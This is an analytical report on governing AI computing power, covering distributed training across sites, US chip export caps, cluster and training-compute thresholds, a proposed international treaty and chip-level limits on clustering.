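With DiLoCo, every site must hold and train the whole model. A site stores at least three numbers per parameter: the parameter itself and two running averages used to update it. At 16 bits each, these take up 2.4 terabytes for a 405-billion-parameter model, which would fill the memory of about thirty H100s and leave no room for intermediate results. A company campus can easily meet this requirement, but it excludes almost every volunteer. Each participant in Covenant-72B needed eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, and the software still had to move data in and out of the chips' memory to make room.

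The alternative is to split the model between sites. *Agora* (2026), a report by Pluralis Research, describes how 330 contributors trained Pluralis-8B over 40 days, each holding only some of the model's layers. Small machines can then take part, but they must pass intermediate results to one another at every step. The run processed 63 percent as many training tokens per unit of computing power as a cluster of H100s would have, so it needed about 1.6 times the computing power for the same job. This overhead may shrink for larger models, because the arithmetic grows with the square of the layers' width, while the data passed between layers grows only in proportion to the width.

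Coordination also takes time. INTELLECT-1's sites trained for about 38 minutes and then spent 7 minutes exchanging updates, so they were idle for nearly a sixth of the run. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, still describes DiLoCo's exchanges as heavy on bandwidth and easily disrupted by slow or failed participants. Its method lets the sites agree only approximately, which keeps the chips busier but can slow learning. Open projects must also check the updates that strangers send. Covenant's software tests a sample of them to see whether they improve the model, and gives low scores to participants who seem to have copied someone else's work. Covenant also had fewer participants than its team had planned for, and the team had to extend the training schedule to reach its target.

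The loss of quality depends on the number of copies and is generally smaller for larger models. Charles and colleagues found that, with eight copies, a model of 35 million parameters had an error 3.9 percent higher than with ordinary training, but at 2.4 billion parameters the difference was only 1.1 percent. They conclude that DiLoCo keeps improving relative to ordinary training as models grow. With four copies, however, the difference stayed at about 0.3 percent from 2.4 billion to 10 billion parameters. The researchers did not tune the larger models individually, which may have affected the outcome, but these figures are as consistent with a small lasting loss as with one that disappears.

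Training becomes less efficient as the number of model copies grows. Google's decoupled method lost some quality when the number of groups rose from 8 to 16, at least on a small model. Epoch AI calculates from the scaling study that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the training computation, and that 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computation for the same result. The second figure extends the trend more than a thousandfold beyond the data, so it is little more than a guess. The sixfold increase would not apply to a company with a dozen campuses, but it could make training impractical for a network of thousands of volunteers.

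### What counts as one cluster

The eight groups that trained Google's 12-billion-parameter model were a single cluster in the usual sense, because they were networked for one task. They would count as at least four clusters if a cluster had to be in one building, and possibly as many as eight if it had to have fast links throughout.

Link speed is a poor way to decide whether chips at separate sites should count together. The 2022 US chip rule set its threshold at 600 gigabytes a second for each chip, whereas Google's groups of chips trained together over links of at most 0.6 gigabytes a second. Joint training also doesn't suddenly become impossible below a certain speed, because developers can make up for slower links by exchanging updates less often. Any cut-off would be an administrative choice, much like the 20 percent line for uranium.

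Location matters more for oversight because, as Epoch AI notes, many proposals for monitoring AI rely on leading models being trained in large data centres or in groups of them joined by dedicated fibre. Training across company campuses fits that assumption, since each campus is still very large and has a known owner. Volunteer training doesn't fit it, but remains far smaller. In both cases, the total computation in a training run is a steadier measure than location, because it depends mainly on the model and the amount of text, wherever the chips are.

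## US limits on how many chips a country may receive

Limiting the performance of each chip doesn't limit how many chips a buyer can order. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which also limited the total computing power most countries could import. The Trump administration abandoned it that May, before companies had to comply. A January 2026 rule again limited quantity, capping chip sales to China at a share of US sales.

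### Three groups of countries

Earlier US controls had tried to keep even small numbers of advanced chips from the armed forces and intelligence services of China and a few other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called the new rule a "logical extension" of these controls, aimed at clusters large enough to train the most advanced models. Chinese companies had been buying controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries that the older rules did not cover. BIS also feared that thieves could copy a finished model from any country where a developer stored it.

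The rule required a licence to export the most powerful chips, those in the top band of the 2023 thresholds, anywhere in the world. It set different terms for three groups of countries.

| Group | Examples | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 18 close allies | Britain, Germany, Japan, Taiwan | No licence needed if the buyer certified that it would follow certain conditions |
| Most other countries | India, Israel, Poland, Singapore, Switzerland | Licences up to a national allocation |
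| Countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau | China, Iran, North Korea, Russia | Licences normally refused |

The limits depended on where the buyer's parent company had its headquarters as well as where the chips were going. An Indian company building a data centre in France, for example, could not use the exemption for France. Buyers in the allied countries had to promise not to rent outsiders enough computing power to train a leading model.

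eCFR's *Regional stability*, from the government's online copy of its regulations, sets the allocation for each country in the middle group at 790 million TPP (total processing performance) for 2025 to 2027. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so this comes to

790,000,000 / 15,800 = 50,000 H100s

The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) used the same round number. It offered to double the limit for governments that aligned their policies on export controls, clean energy and technology security with those of the United States. BIS would normally approve licences until a country reached its allocation, and refuse them afterwards. BIS planned to count only chips it had licensed since the start of 2025, so any that a country had stocked up on in 2024 would not have counted towards its allocation.

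Among the chips it covered, this total removed the benefit of buying weaker ones in larger numbers, since three A100s would have used up about as much of it as one H100. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, shows how counting chips instead can mislead. It describes 50,000 H100s, worth about $1.25 billion, as roughly double the computing power behind GPT-4, which OpenAI trained on about 25,000 A100s. There would be twice as many chips, but in TPP the allocation is more than six times as large:

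790,000,000 / (25,000 × 5,000) ≈ 6.3

CSIS also warned that the allocation would shrink as chips improved, because it would cover only about 13,200 of Nvidia's newer GB300s. Those would provide the same total computing power as the larger number of older chips, but a country's share of the world total would shrink because leading developers were adding more computing power every year.

The rule was largely meant to cause that relative decline. According to CSIS, it aimed to keep the middle group at least a generation behind the most advanced models, which took 10²⁶ FLOP to train. At 30 percent utilisation, 50,000 H100s in one cluster could do that much computation in about eleven weeks. A determined country could therefore have used its allocation for one or more training runs of that size. The limit would have held it back only as leading developers moved on to larger runs.

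### What the national total left out

The allocation was less of a national total than it appeared, because several kinds of import did not count towards it.

| Route into a middle-group country | Limit | Counted in the national total? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary licence | 50,000 H100s per country, or 100,000 with a government agreement | Yes |
| Small orders without a licence | About 1,700 H100s per buyer per year | No |
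| Company vetted for one country | About 100,000 H100s by the end of 2025, 270,000 by 2026 and 320,000 by 2027 | No |
| Company from a close ally, vetted for many countries | 7 percent of the company's own AI computing power | No |
| Data-centre chips below the top band | None | No |

A company counted as vetted once four US government departments had approved it after checking its security, suppliers and ties to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains that such a company received its own allocation, separate from its host country's. A company vetted for one country could therefore have installed more than six times the national allocation there, and a second could have done the same.

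Companies from the United States and its close allies faced limits based on their total AI computing power. According to *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a guide to the rule by the law firm Perkins Coie, they could put no more than 7 percent of that power in any one middle-group country and 25 percent in the whole group. Companies headquartered in the United States also had to keep at least half of it there. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s could have placed 70,000 of them in Malaysia, and more as its computing power grew.

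The fixed limit of 50,000 thus applied to buyers that BIS had not vetted. BIS intended this, and hoped the limit would push companies to accept its security conditions. But no one could tell from the national allocation how much computing power a country might end up with. The 1954 uranium formula, by comparison, covered a country's whole stock of material enriched to between 10 and 20 percent.

A second gap was that chips below the top TPP threshold did not count toward a country's total, while chips above it counted in full. A middle-group country could therefore have imported any number of H20s. Chinese companies reportedly ordered 1.3 million H20s in early 2025, with a combined TPP of about 3.1 billion. That is nearly four times the national allocation, but none of it would have counted if a middle-group country had bought the chips.

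### Small orders

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exempted small orders so that universities, hospitals and ordinary businesses could buy chips without waiting for a licence. *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* sets the limit at 26.9 million TPP (total processing performance) per buyer per calendar year, or about 1,700 H100s. BIS considered this well below what a developer would need to train one of the most advanced models.

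That is true of one buyer in one year. At 30 percent utilisation, 1,700 H100s could do about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, slightly less than the estimate for GPT-4. But the allowance renewed every January, and every separately owned company had its own. If ten companies had each ordered the maximum in 2025, 2026 and 2027, together they would have received

10 × 3 × 26.9 million = 807 million TPP

This is more than the whole national allocation, and none of it would have counted against that limit. IAEA inspectors face a similar difficulty when a government removes uranium in amounts too small to reach a significant quantity.

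The exemption prevented the simplest ways of combining orders. BIS added up each buyer's purchases from all sellers, so a buyer could not get around the limit by dividing an order among them. It also counted by ultimate parent company, so a buyer could not multiply its allowance by setting up subsidiaries. Sellers had to ship directly to the buyer, notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP (about 200 H100s), and send BIS a signed certificate from each buyer. A pattern of identical orders from unrelated companies would probably have shown up in those records.

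It would still have been lawful. The exemption did not allow a buyer to pass the chips on to another company in the same country, but the certificate contained nothing about renting out their computing time. One developer could have rented clusters from ten owners and trained a single model across them with methods like DiLoCo. An owner from a close ally could also have had its chips counted against the limit of the local company that operated them, which would have let one US cloud provider own the chips at many small sites, each with its own allowance.

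Similarly, the rule limited each country's total but not the combined total across countries, so a developer could have used chips in several countries for the same training run.

A lower limit per buyer would have made all this more laborious, but it would also have required more hospitals and universities to apply for licences. BIS could instead have counted small orders towards the national total while still exempting them from licensing. It was already collecting the certificates needed to count them.

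### The arguments over the rule

The government's main argument was that chips had become too widely available for officials to track each one. CSIS describes the limits as a way to reduce the surplus available to smugglers and front companies, so that fewer chips reached China. BIS added that slower diffusion would give governments time to understand the risks of each generation of models before the largest clusters spread. It also thought a three-year allocation would help industry plan.

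Companies in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia already needed a licence for every purchase of advanced chips, and the rule would have let them make small purchases without one. The limits would not have affected most existing data centres, since CSIS, using figures from SemiAnalysis, estimates that the United States has more than half of the world's AI data-centre capacity and that it and its close allies together have more than three-quarters.

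CSIS nevertheless thought the rule might defeat its own purpose. The rule put Poland and the Baltic states, among the firmest supporters of US policy on Russia, in the same middle group as Yemen. CSIS thought such countries might slowly build their own AI industries, less advanced but free of US control, much as Western governments had tried to depend less on China. It did not expect them to turn to China at once. The rule might also have encouraged open models. It restricted exports of the most advanced models trained on US-controlled chips unless the developer published the weights, and CSIS noted that Chinese companies already led in publishing theirs.

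Critics also objected to the rule's complexity. Companies from close allies had to meet 19 requirements to qualify for vetted status, and Perkins Coie called the export controls arguably the most complicated that BIS had ever issued. Large US cloud companies already did much of what BIS asked, but new companies in India or Indonesia would have had to start from scratch, and many had Chinese networking equipment to replace.

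Malaysia stood to lose the most. CSIS reports that Malaysia's data-centre capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts in 2027, with nearly half of that suited to the latest Nvidia chips. An eight-chip server of the H200's generation draws about 10 kilowatts, so the national allocation of 50,000 such chips would have needed about 60 megawatts, excluding cooling, or less than 2 percent of the planned capacity. Vetted companies would have had to fill the rest, and Oracle, which planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, was likely to exceed its 7 percent limit.

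But Malaysia is also the best example of what worried BIS. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was expected to lease 628 megawatts of data-centre capacity there by 2027, about ten times the power needed to run the chips in the national allocation. If Chinese companies can rent that much computing power there, a ban on shipping chips to China loses much of its effect. The critics seem right that the rule put many friendly countries in the wrong group. They have less of an answer to Chinese companies working through third countries, a problem that a better list of allies would not solve.

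### A rule withdrawn but still in print

No one found out which side was right. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that BIS told its enforcement staff to disregard the rule, whose main requirements were to apply from 15 May 2025. BIS promised to publish a formal repeal and, later, a replacement. It had also set up a public dashboard to show how much of its allocation each country had used. The dashboard was last updated on 15 January 2025, the day the rule appeared in the Federal Register.

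The repeal evidently took longer than the announcement suggested. The online regulations of 8 June 2026 still contained the allocation of 790 million TPP per country. In late August, the copy on CustomsMobile still included the requirement to file a separate licence application for each country with an allocation. An exporter who read only the regulations would have thought the national limits were in force.

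### The January 2026 rule for H200s

The next limit on quantity applied to China itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January 2026. Until then BIS had presumed that it would refuse licences to send advanced AI chips to China. It now considers applications case by case if a chip is below two thresholds:

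- a TPP of 21,000
- a memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip exchanges data with its memory, of 6,500 gigabytes per second

BIS gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, while the B30A, with an estimated TPP of 30,000, would be too powerful. BIS also included memory, which dealt with the weakness in the 2023 thresholds that had allowed the H20.

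A chip below these thresholds still needs a licence if it exceeds the older ones, and the exporter must also meet a limit on quantity. For each product, the total TPP shipped to China and Macau may not exceed half the total TPP shipped to US customers for use in the United States. Both totals run from when the product first went on sale to US customers until the exporter applies for the licence. Because both totals are for the same chip, comparing TPP is equivalent to comparing the number of chips.

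The rule thus joins a quality threshold to a quantity threshold. The first determines which chips China may receive and the second determines how many, but the second is a ratio and sets no absolute total. Whenever an exporter sells two more H200s in the United States, it may sell one more to China. Each eligible product also has its own allowance. If US customers have received *N*₁ units of a product with a TPP of *T*₁, *N*₂ units of a product with a TPP of *T*₂, and so on, the most that China could receive is

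0.5 × (*N*₁*T*₁ + *N*₂*T*₂ + …)

BIS says that chips less advanced than the H200 are also eligible. If Nvidia still had H100s to sell, it could apply to send China half as many as US customers had ever bought, on top of its H200s.

A ratio has an advantage over a fixed number because it discourages chips made only for China, like the H800 and the H20. A new chip of that kind would have no US sales, so its allowance would be zero. According to the rule's summary, a chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out.

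BIS wrote that the conditions should keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. US companies also buy newer chips that China cannot have, so the 50 percent ratio serves that aim better than it might seem to. But the ratio does not guarantee a gap of any particular size, because China's allowance for the older chips would stay the same if US companies bought fewer new ones.

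The buyer must also explain how it will stop military users from accessing the chips, including remotely, and a US laboratory must test a sample from each shipment before it leaves. Only exports from the United States qualify, so chips made in Taiwan must pass through the United States first. BIS still presumes that it will refuse sales to Chinese companies' sites outside China. A Chinese company may therefore have a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Malaysia.

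### What half of US sales would amount to

IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimates the size of the cap. If US customers bought slightly under two million H200s and MI325Xs in 2025, China could receive about 890,000 chips. Counting each of them as an H200 gives

890,000 × 15,800 ≈ 14 billion TPP

The real figure would be somewhat higher if many of the chips were MI325Xs, but it could not exceed 18.7 billion because every eligible chip is below 21,000. The US sales figure is an assumption that the brief does not document. It may also be too low for this purpose, because the rule counts everything shipped since a product's launch, not just one year's sales.

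Even the lower figure is almost 18 times the 790 million TPP that the Diffusion Rule would have allowed Poland or India over three years. The two administrations had different aims, and the earlier rule would have allowed China almost nothing, but the comparison shows that a limit set as a ratio can allow a lot of chips when the seller's home market is very large.

IAPS calculates that 890,000 of these chips would raise China's total processing power by more than 250 percent over what it would otherwise have in 2026. That implies a starting point of about 360,000 H100-equivalents, but Huawei's planned shipments for 2026 could alone amount to as many as 960,000. On that estimate, the imports would nearly match Huawei's output for the year rather than more than triple the national total. Either way, the addition would be very large, and it would be larger still for running finished models because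 the H200 has fast memory.

The cap applies to an exporter's total shipments to China, not to shipments to any one buyer or site. IAPS estimates that 280,000 H200s would give DeepSeek as much computing power as Colossus 2, xAI's largest data centre, had in March 2026. The cap permits more than three times that many, enough for three such clusters.

IAPS also argues that US exporters cannot check who uses the chips once they are in China, because Chinese cloud companies would have to do the checking and the Chinese military already buys tools based on commercial models. This is a serious objection to the conditions on users, but it matters less for the cap, which officials can check from shipping records without entering a Chinese data centre.

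The cap has had little effect so far. IAPS expected hundreds of thousands of chips to go to China, and Nvidia had said it was going ahead with production for Chinese customers. But in July 2026, six months after the rule took effect, an official described H200 exports as "minimal". BIS can refuse any application, and the Chinese government can discourage companies from buying, as it did with the H20. An exporter must also show that selling to China would not delay any US order for its advanced chips, including newer models, or use factory capacity needed for them. While US customers are waiting for chips, that condition could stop sales well before they reach the 50 percent cap.

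## Limits on clusters and on training runs

A limit on the total number of chips a country can buy doesn't determine how many of them work together. The January 2026 cap on sales to China would allow three of the world's largest clusters or several thousand small ones. Other rules and proposals add up either the chips in a cluster or the arithmetic in a training run. Both methods include weaker chips, so a buyer can't get around them by using seven H20s in place of each H100. But officials must decide which chips count as part of the same system and find out what their owners use them for.

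### The US cluster definition of 2023

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies to tell the government about their largest computing clusters. It did not limit the size of those clusters. The text in the Federal Register (2023) covers any set of machines that meets three conditions:

- the machines are in a single data centre
- the network connecting them runs at more than 100 gigabits a second (Gbit/s)
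- their combined theoretical peak is 10²⁰ operations a second for training AI

At the H100's 16-bit peak, the third condition works out at

10²⁰ / (989 × 10¹²) ≈ 101,000 H100s

The same capacity would take about 40,000 of the chips in Nvidia's GB200 racks, 128,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs or 676,000 H20s. Machines counted as connected even if data between them had to pass through other machines, so an owner could not avoid the rule by arranging the network as a chain of small groups.

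The order did not specify how to count operations, so the threshold was less exact than it looked. At the H100's 8-bit rate, the threshold would be about 50,000 chips. Nvidia also advertises a doubled rate for "sparse" arithmetic, in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a model, and using that rate would halve the number again. Counting a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, at 16 bits, would give 202,000 chips. Total processing performance (TPP) weights operations by bit length, which largely removes the discrepancy between 8-bit and 16-bit counts.

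In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a permanent reporting rule that settled two of these questions. It excluded sparse arithmetic and counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. It did not specify the number format, so the threshold could still mean either 50,000 or 100,000 H100s.

BIS also proposed to raise the network speed threshold to 300 Gbit/s and to drop the requirement that the machines be in a single data centre. The higher threshold would have made little difference within a data centre, since each chip in DeepSeek's cluster had its own 400 Gbit/s adapter. Dropping the location requirement mattered more, because under the order a company could have put 60,000 H100s in each of two neighbouring data centres and reported neither, however fast the fibre between them.

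Under the proposed rule, that company could still have avoided reporting by keeping the connection below 300 Gbit/s. It could still have used the slower connection for joint training, because DiLoCo needs only a small fraction of that speed.

Reporting would have placed only a small burden on industry. BIS estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for clusters or models, and that the new reports would take them a combined 5,000 hours a year, about 330 hours each if there were 15. Companies would have reported every quarter, including on their plans for the next six months. BIS had already sent a compulsory survey in January 2024 to companies it believed were developing the largest models.

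President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says the order proved that governments can run a reporting system of this kind, but notes that nobody tested the accuracy of the reports against companies with a reason to cheat. The order was also a fairly easy test, because it covered about a dozen well-known companies whose largest data centres are already in the news.

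### A limit of 16 H100s

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a cluster limit about 6,300 times lower. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organisation whose leaders expect that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would cause human extinction. Their draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead, bans large training runs and puts all but the smallest clusters under international monitoring. They acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist.

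The draft defines a "covered chip cluster" as any set of AI chips with more capacity than 16 H100s. A set can exceed the limit in either of two ways:

total processing performance: 16 × 15,824 = 253,184

total memory: 16 × 80 = 1,280 gigabytes

Chips belong to the same set if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers total more than 25 Gbit/s, or if they are networked to work on a task together. Any one of these is enough, whereas the US order required both a shared location and fast links. Inspectors do not have to prove anything about the wiring if the chips are in the same place. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building would count even if nobody had connected them. The shared-task test covers training across several sites, however slow the links.

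The memory limit makes a large difference for some chips. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and 96 gigabytes of memory:

253,184 / 2,368 ≈ 106.9

1,280 / 96 ≈ 13.3

An owner would therefore exceed the processing limit with 107 H20s, but the memory limit with only 14.

| Chip | Memory, gigabytes | Chips needed to exceed the processing limit | Chips needed to exceed the memory limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 | 17 | 17 |
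| H200 | 141 | 17 | 10 |
| H20 | 96 | 107 | 14 |

Fourteen H20s have about the processing power of two H100s, so on their own they are little use for training a large model. Scher and colleagues included memory because of distributed training. With DiLoCo, each site has to hold the whole model, so limiting a site's memory also limits the size of the model it can help train. At three 16-bit numbers per parameter, 1,280 gigabytes could hold about 213 billion parameters, with no room for intermediate results. This limit would keep small sites from helping to train the largest models, but not one the size of Covenant-72B, which needs about 430 gigabytes on the same basis.

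Governments would have 120 days to locate every covered cluster and bring it into a declared facility. They would register each chip's type, location, connections and any serial number, and update the register at least every 90 days. They would give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had certified their destruction. Splitting a cluster to get below the limit or rotating chips between sites to defeat monitoring would violate the treaty.

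The limit of 16 H100s would determine whether an owner has to accept monitoring, whereas the IAEA uses its significant quantity only to plan inspections.

### Why the limit is so low

Scher and colleagues derived the cluster limit from the training runs they want to prevent. Their draft bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires advance approval for runs above 10²² FLOP. They assume that an unmonitored developer would use 8-bit numbers, on which an H100 peaks at about 1,979 trillion operations a second, and would achieve half of that peak:

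16 × 1,979 × 10¹² × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

At this rate, 16 H100s reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ FLOP in two years. The table extends their calculation to larger clusters, assuming no loss of efficiency, and adds their estimates of how hard each cluster would be to find.

| Unmonitored cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | How hard to find |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 2 years | Challenging |
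| 100 | 4 months | Possibly quite difficult below this size |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Easy |

A cluster large enough to find easily could complete a banned training run in about a day, while one small enough to be harmless is very hard to find. Scher and colleagues chose a limit that would slow a violator down, even though it would be difficult to enforce. They think it might even have to fall to eight H100s. They also considered starting with the largest clusters and adding smaller ones later, which would be easier for inspectors but give governments more time to hide chips.

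Several small clusters working together would be a greater problem than a single one. Twenty-four sites with 16 H100s each could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a month, if the distance between them didn't slow the training. At the draft's price of $500,000 for 16 chips, the hardware would cost $12 million, which almost any government could afford. The draft counts these sites as one cluster because they share a task, but inspectors would have to discover the connection. Each site could pass for a small business with a few servers, and low-communication training methods would produce little traffic between them.

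The draft relies on sales records, whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and surprise inspections to find such sites. It also says that few powerful chips will probably be unaccounted for once governments have registered the larger clusters. This seems reasonable for private groups, which would have to buy chips in a monitored market, but less so for a government that sets aside a few hundred of its own chips before the first inspection.

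### Limits on total training computation

Rules on training runs set thresholds by the total number of operations, regardless of the cluster used. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities", and its developer must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Executive Order 14110 required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. California's governor vetoed a bill with a threshold of 10²⁶ in 2024, but California and New York have since enacted laws with the same threshold.

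A threshold on training compute counts operations the same way on every chip. At 30 percent of peak performance, 10,000 H100s would reach a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in 39 days, and 10,000 H20s would reach it in almost nine months. A developer therefore can't avoid the threshold by using weaker chips or by spreading them over several sites.

Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, give further reasons for using training computation. It roughly tracks what a model can do, developers can estimate it before they start, and the highest levels cost so much that a threshold set there leaves out universities and small companies. They recommend using it only as a filter to decide which models deserve closer examination, because the amount of computation does not show how dangerous a model is. Some models do harm with little computation, and better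 methods keep reducing the amount a given capability requires.

The choice of threshold greatly affects which models a rule covers. Scher and colleagues use estimates of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek's R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both below the European threshold. GPT-4, at about 2 × 10²⁵, is above that threshold but below the American one. The MIRI draft, with its limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, would have banned all three. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above that limit.

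Training computation is harder to observe than a cluster. A large data centre is visible from the air and draws a lot of power, but neither its appearance nor its power use shows whether the owner is training one large model or a hundred small ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the European and American rules both rely on figures from the developers, with no independent technical check.

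Cloud companies could provide a partial check, because they already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long. These records put an upper limit on a customer's computation, but they don't show what the customer did with the chips. For example, a customer who rents 10,000 H100s for 39 days can do at most about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations on 16-bit numbers. Researchers have trained software to recognise AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic, and it was right 95 percent of the time across ten kinds of model. Nobody has systematically tested it on customers who try to disguise their work, and it becomes less accurate when customers divide the work between providers.

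Developers can also get a better model without adding much to its own training computation. In distillation, they train a new model on the answers of a stronger one, so the new model benefits from the computation used to train the stronger one. Fine-tuning an existing model can have a similar effect. The MIRI draft therefore sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of models that predate the treaty, many of which anyone can already download.

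Whether a threshold covers later stages of training depends on how the rule defines training. The BIS proposal and the MIRI draft both count reinforcement learning as training, but neither counts the computation used to run a finished model, which can be just as large. Producing about 44 trillion tokens with DeepSeek's V3, for example, would take as much computation as training it did.

This matters more now that developers improve a model's answers by letting it work on a problem for longer. Scher and colleagues concede that, once someone has trained a dangerous model, limiting training is no longer enough and governments would need more intrusive controls on the model's use. They offer this as a reason to act early. It is also a reason to keep counting clusters, because a limit on hardware restricts both training and running models.

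### Who a low limit covers

A low limit covers more ordinary users, and their number grows as chips improve. A single server with eight B300s has a TPP of about 480,000, nearly twice the MIRI limit. A university department with one such server would have to move it into a monitored facility or accept monitoring on site. Every participant in Covenant-72B would have faced the same choice, since the project required each of them to have eight B200s.

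Scher and colleagues are right that very few individuals own more than 16 H100s, and that nobody would exceed the limit with a few old game consoles. But their definition includes hardware that someone could repurpose for AI and counts all the chips in one place, so a site with about 53 gaming computers would exceed the limit if each had a chip just under the 4,800 TPP line in the US export rules. A large internet café or a university computer room might qualify. The draft could exempt machines that nobody uses for AI, but inspectors would then have to check how people use them.

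A higher cluster threshold leaves more computing power unreported. Under the 2023 order, a company could have owned 90,000 H100s without reporting the cluster, and at 30 percent of peak performance those chips could have completed a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about six weeks. The company would still have had to report the model, because the order had a separate threshold for training runs. Using both thresholds makes sense because the government can then learn which companies are able to train a large model as well as which ones are training one.

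How low a limit should be depends on what the rule requires of those above it. The American threshold was probably too high for a rule that only required reports. At the price in the MIRI draft, 10,000 H100s cost more than $300 million, and a company that can pay that can also handle 330 hours of paperwork a year. A limit of 16 is much harder to justify for routine reporting, and makes sense only to someone who believes that a single hidden training run could be catastrophic.

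### Cost, privacy and algorithmic progress

The treaty would impose burdens well beyond paperwork. Scher and colleagues say that large data centres could remain in place and in private hands, while owners of small clusters could move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers do now. That would suit many companies, but not those that keep chips on their own premises because their data is sensitive. The greatest loss would be the useful models that nobody could train. Scher and colleagues accept this loss because they consider even a 10 percent chance of extinction intolerable. Someone who thinks the danger is much smaller could still support a cluster register without the ban.

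Privacy is harder to protect. Before any training run above 10²² FLOP, an amount of computation 16 H100s can do in a week, the developer would have to give inspectors access to all its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be present and approve the run. The draft requires supervision and a log of what inspectors look at, and forbids them to remove data or storage devices. These rules could prevent inspectors from copying files, but not from remembering a useful idea, so American and Chinese companies would in effect be showing their methods to officials from the other country.

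Meters inside the chips might eventually replace some of these inspections by reporting only how much computation a chip has done. The H100 already has counters that track its operations, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and an owner can access them through the chip's built-in software. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, no working prototype of a secure meter exists. It cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had one.

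Algorithmic progress is the most serious objection to any fixed limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three to give the same protection. The treaty would eventually cover ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable and perhaps impossible to enforce. A single invention can also reduce the computation needed suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is thought to have contributed about two years' worth of progress.

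In response, they propose restricting the research itself. Training runs above 10²² FLOP could use only methods on an approved list, and governments would ban work that makes general AI more capable or undermines monitoring. They say such a ban would normally be a bad idea, but they see no other way to keep the limit useful. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, few enough for governments to interview them and protect informants among them.

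This reply is consistent, but it gives up much of the advantage of controlling hardware, which is that inspectors can count chips. A new algorithm may exist only in a researcher's head or on a laptop. The cluster limit might remain useful for two or three years without the research ban, but adding the ban would make the treaty depend on something much harder to verify.

European regulators, by contrast, face pressure to raise their threshold. The computation used for leading models has doubled about every six months, so a threshold that covers only the leading developers today will soon cover many others. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports a recommendation to raise the European figure tenfold, to 10²⁶, and to review it regularly. At that rate of growth, the computation used for leading models would also increase tenfold in about 20 months. Regulators have to decide whether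 the threshold should keep up with the largest models, which would mean raising it, or keep covering a particular capability, which would mean lowering it.

### Chips that connect only to an approved set

All these rules assume that owners can combine chips freely and that officials must find out when they do. Manufacturers might instead build chips that cannot be combined without permission. Researchers at RAND, a US think tank, proposed one such design, the "fixed set", in a 2024 report on how chips with built-in limits might qualify for exemption from US export controls. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes it as a group, or pod, of chips that can connect only to one another. Somebody would have to authorise replacements for broken chips. The pod's chips would also have to stop working if anyone tampered with the restriction.

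A more flexible version would cap how many other chips each chip can communicate with, and only a regulator or another trusted body could change the cap. The chips would check the cap regularly and shut down connections if it had been lowered. Manufacturers could also encrypt the traffic between chips, and regulators could then limit cluster size by controlling who receives the keys. Future chips may have the encryption hardware anyway, because customers want to protect their models from theft.

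*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains how such limits might block large training runs while still letting people use finished models. Chips would be grouped into pods, with fast links inside each pod and slow links between pods, just fast enough to carry questions and answers. Developers usually spread training over thousands of chips, so pods of around a hundred might be too small for large training runs but still large enough to run a finished model.

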